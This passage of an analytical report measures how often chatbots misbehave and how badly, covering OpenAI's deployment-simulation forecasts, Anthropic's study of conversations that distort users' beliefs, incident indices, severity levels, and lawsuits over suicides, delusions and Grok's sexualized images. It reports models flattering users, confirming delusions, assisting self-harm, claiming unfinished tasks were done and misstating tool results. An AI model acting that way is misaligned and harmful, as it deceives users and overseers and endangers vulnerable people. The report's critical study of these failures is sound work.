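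To get the figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such signs look like, asked outside experts to review them, and used a detection system to flag conversations that matched. Any such system produces false alarms, which inflate the estimate most when what it detects is rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 is in crisis, and the system flags all of them but also one in 1,000 of the others. Among a million users, it would flag 100 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The reported share would be 0.11%, 11 times the true share. Missed cases lower the estimate. OpenAI acknowledged the problem but gave no error rates for its system, so the shares could be much too high or much too low.

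Measuring by the week also affects the share of users counted. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share would still be 0.15%. If different people did each week, it would be 52 times as high, or 7.8%.

None of these figures measures misconduct by the model. A user who mentions a suicide plan counts the same whether ChatGPT gives them the number of a crisis line or encourages them. The figures also can't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because OpenAI had no comparable figures for people who don't use it. Attachment is a partial exception, since a chatbot's manner can encourage it. OpenAI does not seem to have published newer figures for the share of users affected, and its later figures are about ChatGPT's replies.

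### Whether the replies improved

OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of poor replies in live conversations by 65% for severe mental health symptoms, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance, compared with the August 15, 2025 version. A poor reply is one that doesn't fully comply with the company's guidelines, so the term covers minor lapses as well as dangerous ones.

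The updated model also did better on difficult test conversations about mental health, where an automated grader found that 92% of its replies complied with the guides, up from 27%. The share rose from 77% to 91% for self-harm and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. Clinicians found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. But they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good reply is partly a matter of opinion.

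A 65% fall means little without a starting rate. It could take the share of poor replies from 40% to 14%, or from 0.4% to 0.14%, and OpenAI published neither the starting nor the final rate for live conversations. Error rates on the difficult tests can't be used instead because, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, they don't represent average use. The company's claims for newer models have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports safer answers to challenging requests than GPT-5.6 Sol gave.

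Some independent evidence suggests that the models improved. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with delusional, conspiratorial or pseudoscientific ideas. For half of them, research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface. In those conversations, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behavior as GPT-5, on a measure that combines frequency and intensity. GPT-5 still flattered the user and rarely pushed back.

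The other half of the conversations went through the API, which programmers use to build a model into their own software. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly there as in the chat interface, and one API model completely reversed its behavior within two months. Most outside researchers test through the API because it is cheaper, so their results may not reflect how chatbots behave with ordinary users.

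### Replaying conversations before release

OpenAI has since published absolute rates of bad replies as part of its work on predicting how a new model will behave. The company described the method in December 2025 as "production evaluations" and now calls it deployment simulation. *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the safety document for a model released in March 2026, reports a pilot of the method.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply in place of the old model's. A language model grader checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, OpenAI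 uses the same grader to check real conversations with the new model and see how far off the forecast was. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026.

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicated was not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
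| Claiming to have finished a task when it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Misstating or inventing results from its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging harmful dependency | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

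GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional or similar beliefs in about one reply in 19,000 and gave unsafe help with self-harm in about one in 27,000. Dishonesty about facts, tools and finished work was far more common, with each kind appearing in roughly one reply in 300 to 500.

Dividing these rates by the October shares of messages doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails a person in distress, because the two sets of figures cover different models, months and users, and their definitions don't match. For example, a model can encourage dependency in a user who hasn't yet shown any sign of attachment. For suicide and self-harm, the division gives a failure rate of 7% (3.7 bad replies against 50 messages with signs of suicidal thoughts), but for emotional reliance it gives an impossible 107% (32.1 against 30).

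The rate of encouraging dependency rose from 12.6 per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4, about two and a half times as high. The GPT-5.2 rate comes from about 25 cases in some 200,000 conversations, which gives a 95% Poisson interval of roughly 8 to 18 per 100,000. The GPT-5.4 rate is well above that range, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The rise in reinforced delusions is less certain, because the GPT-5.2 rate comes from only about seven cases. These figures cover only the "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, so they don't directly contradict the improvement that OpenAI announced in October. But they suggest that a lower rate after one update may not last through the next few.

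Changes in what users ask for may partly explain why misbehavior rates rise and fall. Williams and colleagues found that these rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, of how often it would secretly use the browser as a calculator, was too low by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors arose because the test setup differed from the live product. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

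Replaying conversations gave better predictions than OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by at least half from one model to the next. The replayed conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, and the usual test did so in seven.

A much simpler method, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, did about as well overall. The researchers had predicted that their replays would do better, but their final test didn't support this. The replays were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but their average score was slightly worse. Many rates hardly changed between the two models, which made the simple assumption hard to beat. Of the 11 rates that changed by at least half, the replays were closer for eight. Developers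 most need warning of these large changes, although they can't know in advance which rates will change that much.

The researchers improved their test setup and revised the forecasts in April 2026, after GPT-5.4's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts were therefore a fair test of the method, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release the model.

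The method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. If a chatbot sends a billion replies a day, behavior slightly rarer than that could still occur thousands of times daily. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Most of the serious incidents on the list of 18 were public scandals over behavior that may have been at least this rare, so a forecast that found no problems would not have ruled them out.

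The method may also miss problems that develop over a long conversation, because the new model writes only one reply and everything before it comes from a conversation with the old model. For example, a replay may not reveal that a new model tends to lead users step by step into delusions. The researchers tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but they describe those experiments as preliminary. Their sample also excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data.

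Because outsiders can't replay private conversations, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested public ones as a substitute, using WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. According to Williams and colleagues, forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones.

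Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another model imitate those systems' responses. A third model, asked to choose between a real run and an imitation, picked the imitation 49.5% of the time, so it could hardly tell them apart. OpenAI was still using the method in September 2026, on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

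### Conversations that could mislead users

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" users, meaning that users could come to believe something false, adopt moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values by leaving decisions to the chatbot.

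A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on each of the three dimensions as none, mild, moderate or severe. For false beliefs, a case is mild if Claude flatters the user or lets a mistaken statistic pass, moderate if it supports a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or makes up information. The researchers found that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. This is a lenient standard for a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

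Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate potential to distort beliefs was probably at least five times as common as severe potential. The researchers studied the content of 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and only about 1,100 conversations in the full sample (0.076%) were severe.

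In most of these conversations, Claude agreed too readily with what the user already believed rather than inventing anything itself, and the user then built on its agreement. In one group of severe cases, users thought that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. Claude treated ordinary events, such as technical glitches, as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

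Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did roughly 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate for software development, which made up about 40% of all use, was below 1%. The average across all conversations therefore understates the risk for someone who mainly asks Claude about relationships.

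Only some of these ratings measure the model's conduct. The rating for false beliefs depends on what Claude told the user, but the ratings for moral judgments and actions depend largely on how much the user left to Claude, and a person may leave many decisions to a chatbot that gives sensible advice. The researchers also found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. Like OpenAI's figures from October 2025, this rate describes the users' condition, not the chatbot's behavior.

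Sharma and colleagues stress that they mainly measured potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or does afterward. They also looked for signs of actual harm, and in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, or about 270, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it. The researchers found no confirmed cases involving moral judgments.

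The researchers regard these rates as a probable lower bound, since most people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't return to the same conversation to say so. That is likely, but a model classified the transcripts, and its false positives could inflate the rates. The published 95% interval for false beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, is very narrow because the sample is so large. It accounts only for random sampling error, and classifier errors could easily matter more.

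Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up than average. Training a chatbot to earn approval could therefore make the problem worse. The share of such conversations in the rated data also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different people may have begun leaving ratings.

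### From a rate to a number of conversations

Even a very low rate produces many cases when a chatbot is popular. Sharma and colleagues take a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day as an example. The expected number with severe potential to distort beliefs is

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 a day.

The rate for beliefs that users seemed to adopt was 0.048%, which by the same calculation gives 48,000 conversations a day. For comparison, the list of serious incidents grew by about 3.5 a year. Few of the 76,000 conversations would pass any of the three tests for a serious incident, and nobody would hear about most of them.

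The calculation assumes that people use the other chatbot as they use Claude. They may not, since Kirgis and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which 70% of consumer ChatGPT use was unrelated to work. If a chatbot has more personal conversations than Claude and behaves as well as Claude in each kind of conversation, its overall rate of harmful behavior will be higher. The figure of 76,000 is useful as an order of magnitude, but not as an estimate for ChatGPT or any other product.

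### Incidents compared with use

Road safety experts measure risk as deaths per mile driven. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to build a similar measure for AI to help insurers judge whether the technology is becoming more reliable. They didn't have the data for an absolute rate, so they compared the growth of incidents with the growth of use since 2023.

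Their incident index combines four series:

- incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve generative AI;
- OpenAI's figures on complaints and content moderation in the European Union, and its reports to the American center for missing and exploited children;
- the accounts that Anthropic banned, and its reports to the same center;
- lawsuits over generative AI, mostly in the United States.

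The usage index combines five series: Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. Spending counts twice to give businesses more weight. The researchers divided each series by its 2023 value, so that it starts at 1, then averaged the series in each index.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Incidents had grown by roughly 100% a year and use by 350%. The ratio of incidents to use had therefore fallen to 19.6% of its 2023 level (3.77 / 19.26).

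To check that no single source drove this result, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio without each of the nine series in turn. It fell every time, ending between 11.2% (without ChatGPT's users) and 30.9% (without the AI Incident Database). They also left out each possible pair of series, and the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases. In the exception, the incident index contained only the two companies' own disclosures, which had hardly any data for 2023, and the index rose to nearly 146 times its starting value.

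These checks are limited because all 45 versions reuse the same nine series. They can reveal that one source is unusual, but they can't detect a bias that most of the sources share. Trout and colleagues acknowledge such weaknesses. They have only three yearly points, too few to establish a trend statistically, and several series lack data for 2023. Companies also have reason to hide failures, so nobody knows how many occur inside businesses. The usage data mostly describe consumers, although the report is about agents that businesses deploy.

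The researchers consider the incident index the weaker of the two because it mixes actual harm with attempted misuse and untested legal claims. It is even weaker as a measure of chatbot behavior, because banned accounts mostly reflect what users tried to do, and the lawsuits include copyright disputes over how companies trained their models. A company that hires more moderators will also find more violations, even if its product hasn't changed. Only the AI Incident Database comes close to counting bad conduct by AI systems, and it depends on press coverage.

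One comparison uses OpenAI's data for both halves of the ratio. Between 2024 and 2025, the company's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell only to 87.5% of its 2024 level. Trout and colleagues suspect that better detection hid a larger improvement. They may be right, but the steepest declines come from comparing unrelated things. For example, the ratio of incidents recorded in a database to business spending on models fell to 8.7% of its earlier level, largely because spending grew 25-fold.

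The ratio would also fall if the models had not improved but some incidents, such as those caused by faulty updates, didn't depend on use. The press can also report only a limited number of cases, however many conversations take place. The share of worrying cases in Anthropic's rated conversations rose through 2025, which is a reason not to assume that the typical personal conversation became safer over that period.

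Trout and colleagues conclude only that use is growing much faster than incidents, and their data support that. An insurer that charges by the amount of use could find that somewhat reassuring. But the incident index nearly quadrupled in two years, and courts and companies have to deal with the total number of cases, which rises whenever use grows faster than the rate per message falls.

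## How severe the failures were

A count of incidents gives an airline chatbot's error about refunds the same weight as a teenager's death. The table below therefore groups the 18 incidents into four severity levels by the worst recorded outcome of each.

| Level | Meaning | Incidents | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offense or embarrassment | Tay, Xiaoice, Luda, Galactica, Bing, Gemini's images, Grok in May 2025, Grok in July 2025 | 8 |
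| 2 | Limited or recoverable harm | Replika, Tessa, Air Canada, ChatGPT's flattery | 4 |
| 3 | Grave or irreversible harm to a person or organization | Grok's sexualized images | 1 |
| 4 | Death, or damage across many organizations | Chai, Character.AI, Meta AI, ChatGPT's suicide and delusion cases, Gemini in Florida | 5 |

The EU AI Act has a single threshold instead of levels. An incident is "serious" if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to serious harm to property or the environment, or to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The conditions on health, infrastructure and property correspond roughly to levels 3 and 4. The condition on fundamental rights could also cover a level 2 incident, such as a chatbot that treats some customers worse because of their ethnicity.

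The OECD's definitions come closer to a scale, with two grades above an ordinary incident. A serious incident involves death or comparable harm, and a disaster exceeds a community's capacity to cope. But the OECD's public Monitor doesn't use either grade to label events. According to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), Grok's images were an incident because they harmed the rights and dignity of the people shown. The Monitor also labels Qantas's job cuts an incident.

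Of the 14 incidents since ChatGPT's release, four are at level 1, four at level 2, one at level 3 and five at level 4. Level 4 means that someone died during or after the conversations, whether or not the chatbot caused the death. No court is known to have found that the chatbot caused the death in any of the five. Five such incidents in four years is a rate of 1.25 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.9.

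The table shows almost no level 3 failures, but it probably undercounts them. Incidents get onto the list when they embarrass a company or somebody dies, while the news rarely covers a person who loses a job or spends a week in a psychiatric ward. Several people say ChatGPT harmed them in such ways, but their cases are grouped into an episode that also includes deaths, so the table shows only the deaths.

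### The suicide cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Her complaint quotes romantic and sexual exchanges, and messages in which the boy mentioned suicide. In the last exchange, he suggested he could come home to the chatbot right away, and it urged him to.

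Character.AI expressed condolences and said that the boy had himself rewritten some of the character's replies to make them explicit. In court it argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case proceed. The judge did not decide what caused the death, because a judge ruling on a request to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

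In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. A settlement is neither an admission nor a finding of fault, and this one means no jury will examine the full logs in the best-known case of its kind.

The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. His parents allege in their complaint that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign, and offered to draft a suicide note. By their count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as their son did, and OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but no one intervened.

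OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had urged the boy to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that he broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The two sides disagree about which of ChatGPT's replies mattered, but their factual claims are compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line one day and help with a suicide note another.

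Seven more suits reached California courts in November 2025, four of them over suicides. *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a similar claim by a Canadian mother against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more cases in October, including the one over the 15-year-old boy from Lebanon. All of these remain allegations, and the plaintiffs' lawyers selected most of the published log excerpts.

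Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a newer suit, unrelated to suicide, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that prevented her seizures. Her death isn't on the list of 18, but it would be a sixth entry at level 4 if enough of the conversations became public.

### The delusion cases

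Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical theory. He came to believe the theory could break the encryption that protects the internet, and he tried to warn the authorities. Brooks asked ChatGPT dozens of times whether any of this was real, and it kept reassuring him. He lost faith in the theory after putting it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Brooks is a plaintiff in one of the November suits.

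In the gravest of these cases, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. He had posted videos of conversations in which ChatGPT agreed that people were plotting against him. His mother's estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT included her in the supposed plot, for example by treating her annoyance over a printer as a sign that she was watching him. Soelberg's history of mental illness began long before these conversations.

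Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes another suit, in which a man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened his existing delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His suit and the Soelberg case both concern people who were already ill, so the plaintiffs have to show that the chatbot made matters worse, which is harder than showing that it gave bad replies.

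### Grok's sexualized images

Nobody disputes that Grok made sexualized images, whereas it may never be settled whether a chatbot contributed to a death. From late December 2025, anyone on X could ask Grok to alter a stranger's photograph. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives "remove her clothes" as a typical request.

The New York Times was one of two groups that estimated how many sexualized images Grok posted on X. For *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, its reporters used one model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 of Grok's images, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's image posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

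The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. CCDH's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, Grok would have made about three million sexualized images in those 11 days.

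The sample also contained 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, from which CCDH estimated a total of about 23,000. That total is the middle of a range, although Vergnolle presents it as a minimum. A count of 101 has a 95% Poisson interval of about 82 to 123, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age could widen that range in either direction.

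The count of three million sexualized Grok images doesn't measure the number of victims. CCDH included images of people in underwear or swimwear as well as those in sexual positions, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. It didn't look at the original photographs or users' requests, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the images must therefore show people who asked for them, or people who don't exist. The OECD's software-written summary nonetheless describes all three million as non-consensual.

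AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined a separate set of more than 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women. Three analyses using different methods found that between two-fifths and two-thirds of Grok's images at the time were of this kind. Even if only one in a hundred of CCDH's three million images showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 30,000 images.

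Some of the victims have sued, including three teenagers in Tennessee, one of whom says that abusers used her yearbook and homecoming photographs (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports on plaintiffs who allege that Grok made naked images from pictures of them as children.

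Only Canada's privacy regulator is known to have reached a formal finding. It found that X and xAI broke federal privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). The commissioner recommended that X suspend Grok until its safeguards improved, but has no power to enforce this (JURIST, *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent*, 2026). The companies rejected the finding, although xAI reportedly accepted some of the recommendations (BetaKit, *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*).

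European regulators could impose large fines but have not reached a decision. Since January 2026, the European Commission has been investigating whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its network. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) has narrowed to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

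Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's AI companies in November 2026, accusing them of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. X's safety team replied that users had deliberately got around the protections. xAI had already sued one such user in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). But in early January, a post from Grok's own account had admitted "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). That admission is weak evidence, because a chatbot may have written it.

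### Did the chatbots cause the harm?

Grok's images harmed people directly, while in the suicide and delusion cases any harm depended on what a person did after reading the chatbot's words. In those cases, the chatbot's involvement could be a coincidence. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide, according to the World Health Organization. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 had the same rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A few dozen lawsuits therefore can't show whether ChatGPT raises the number of deaths, and an increase of a thousand would be undetectable in a total of that size.

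Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their family's. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. At least 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 behaviors and had a language model check every message for each one.

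Chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages.

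The researchers read all the messages that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed that 69 were suicidal and 82 were violent. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after about 10%, or roughly seven messages. The two sides' accounts of the Raine case describe a similar mixture. The chatbot discouraged violence after only 17% of the violent messages. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 33% and 17%. The 17% may be an error, since it is also the figure for discouraging violence.

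The language model agreed with human readers on 78% of the messages they checked, so all percentages based on its labels are approximate. It is also unclear whether romantic messages keep people talking, since people who are already infatuated would both write such messages and talk for longer. Moore and colleagues say that their results are correlations.

Kirgis and colleagues avoided part of this problem. In their 56 conversations, the simulated user started from the same 14 messages and followed the same instructions with each model in each interface, so the differences in behavior probably come from the chatbot. The threefold gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the chat interface is therefore good evidence that a developer's choices affect how much a chatbot reinforces a delusion.

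In the chat interface, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, with a peak at the fourth turn, while GPT-5 did so more and more as the conversation continued. A whole-conversation average hides this difference, which could matter a great deal to someone whose condition is getting worse. GPT-5 also had lapses. When the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital, it kept chatting without questioning how that was possible.

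Each condition had only 14 conversations, so one or two bad ones can noticeably change an average. The two human graders' scores for individual behaviors had a correlation of only 0.41. Some of the real cases involved thousands of messages, far more than the audit's 20 turns, so the audit probably missed the worst behavior.

Neither study can show how common such harm is. Moore and colleagues recruited people because they had been harmed, many of them through a support group, and excluded logs without signs of delusion. The finding that 15.5% of messages showed delusional thinking therefore applies only to these 19 people, and dividing 19 by the number of ChatGPT users would not give a rate of harm. Kirgis and colleagues chose opening messages to elicit misbehavior, and nobody knows how often real users write anything similar.

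The two studies support part of the plaintiffs' argument. Chatbots fed the delusions of real people who came to harm, and a different model would probably have done so less. Researchers would need to follow similar users of different models over time to find out whether fewer people would have come to harm as a result. The answer may also vary with the product. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which a chatbot designed for therapy reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, compared with a waiting list.

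### Why average severity misleads

Only four of the 18 incidents did limited and recoverable harm, although the average level of 2.2 suggests that such harm was typical. Averaging the levels also treats them as evenly spaced, so two embarrassments at level 1 and one death at level 4 have the same average as three cases of wrong advice at level 2.

Most of the harm is in a few entries. The ChatGPT entry on suicide and delusions covers at least nine deaths that lawsuits link to the chatbot, while the other four entries at level 4 cover about five deaths in total. Grok's images are one entry at level 3, though they may have violated more people than all the other incidents combined. They rank below a single death because the scale is based on the worst outcome in each entry, regardless of the number of victims.

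A notorious failure can also do less harm than one that few people noticed. In February 2023 Bing's chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Millions of people read the transcript, and the columnist was unsettled but unharmed. An April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users produced no exchange as famous, but it reached a large share of several hundred million users before OpenAI withdrew it a few days later. Nobody has measured how many of them quit a job or stopped a medicine because ChatGPT praised the idea, but a hypothetical rate of one in 100,000 among 400 million users would mean 4,000 people. Bing's conversation with the columnist could hardly have done comparable damage, though it may well have received more attention.

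A forecast is better with a separate rate for each severity level than with one combined rate. A company that can survive four embarrassing incidents may not survive one involving a death. Four years of data are also much weaker evidence about the rate of deaths than about the overall incident rate.

### Do minor failures foretell grave ones?

If small failures predicted large ones at a fixed ratio, a forecaster could estimate the number of large ones by counting the small ones, and the shortage of grave cases wouldn't matter much. The idea of a fixed ratio comes from industrial safety. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing enough small accidents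 at the bottom would also prevent the deaths at the top.

Heinrich's files have not survived, so nobody can check the numbers. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer who reviewed the successive editions of the book, also objected that managers applied Heinrich's ratio to whole companies, although it referred to accidents of the same kind happening to the same person. Minor injuries are often cuts and sprains, while deaths tend to involve falls from heights, vehicles, electricity or explosions, so a campaign to prevent cuts may do nothing to prevent explosions. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on everyday injuries before an explosion killed 15 workers there in 2005.

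A weaker version of the idea, that small accidents help predict fatal ones, has some support in mining. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) found that, among more than 25,000 American mining establishments, those with more low-severity injuries were more likely to have a death later. But the shape of the triangle depended on the definition of severity, so there was no fixed ratio of small accidents to fatal ones.

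The chatbot list has eight incidents at level 1, four at level 2, one at level 3 and five at level 4, so it doesn't form a triangle with fewer incidents at each higher level. This alone proves little, because the list omits almost all minor failures by design. The distribution among developers is more informative. Microsoft had three of the eight level 1 incidents and nothing worse, while Character.AI and Chai each had a fatal episode with no earlier entry on the list. Ranking developers by their level 1 incidents would have put Microsoft above both of them.

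Severity is more closely related to the cause of a failure. None of the five incidents that began with a change to instructions or training went above level 2. All six at levels 3 and 4 came from long conversations or product policy, which together caused eight of the 13 incidents since ChatGPT's release whose cause is known. If cause and severity were unrelated, all six would fall among those eight about 1.6% of the time (28 of 1,716 possible combinations). That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a link, because anyone who classifies the causes already knows how the cases ended. The causes also overlap, since plaintiffs blame the delusions on the same flattery that OpenAI's update made worse.

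A plausible explanation for the difference is that many people immediately see the effects of a bad edit to a chatbot's instructions, and some of them complain, though most are in no danger. But only the user sees a long private conversation, and he may be vulnerable and may like what the chatbot is telling him. Heinrich's ratio can't hold across processes this different.

Milder failures sometimes come before severe ones of the same kind. Bing's declarations of love showed that long conversations could change a chatbot's behavior, a month before the public learned of the death linked to Chai. Replika's sexual replies to users of unknown age came to light 20 months before the first lawsuit over a Character.AI user's death. ChatGPT's flattery drew complaints four months before the Raine suit. These pairs are easy to find in hindsight, and a fair test would also count the milder failures that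 no severe one followed. Still, they fit Heinrich's original condition that the accidents be of the same kind, which later versions of his triangle dropped.

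## How long failures took to notice and to fix

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively. The company had removed it by Tuesday, April 29, two days after recognizing the problem and five days after users began receiving the update. The version that OpenAI restored also flattered people too much, and a large improvement came only with a new model in August, more than three months after the faulty update.

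The history of a failure has at least four dates: the start, when the behavior first reached users; recognition, when the developer realized something was wrong; the first mitigation, when a change first reduced the behavior; and the lasting fix, after which the behavior stayed rare. A single "time to fix" doesn't show whether a company was slow to notice the failure and needs better monitoring, or was slow to stop it and needs better ways to repair its product.

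### Tay and Bing

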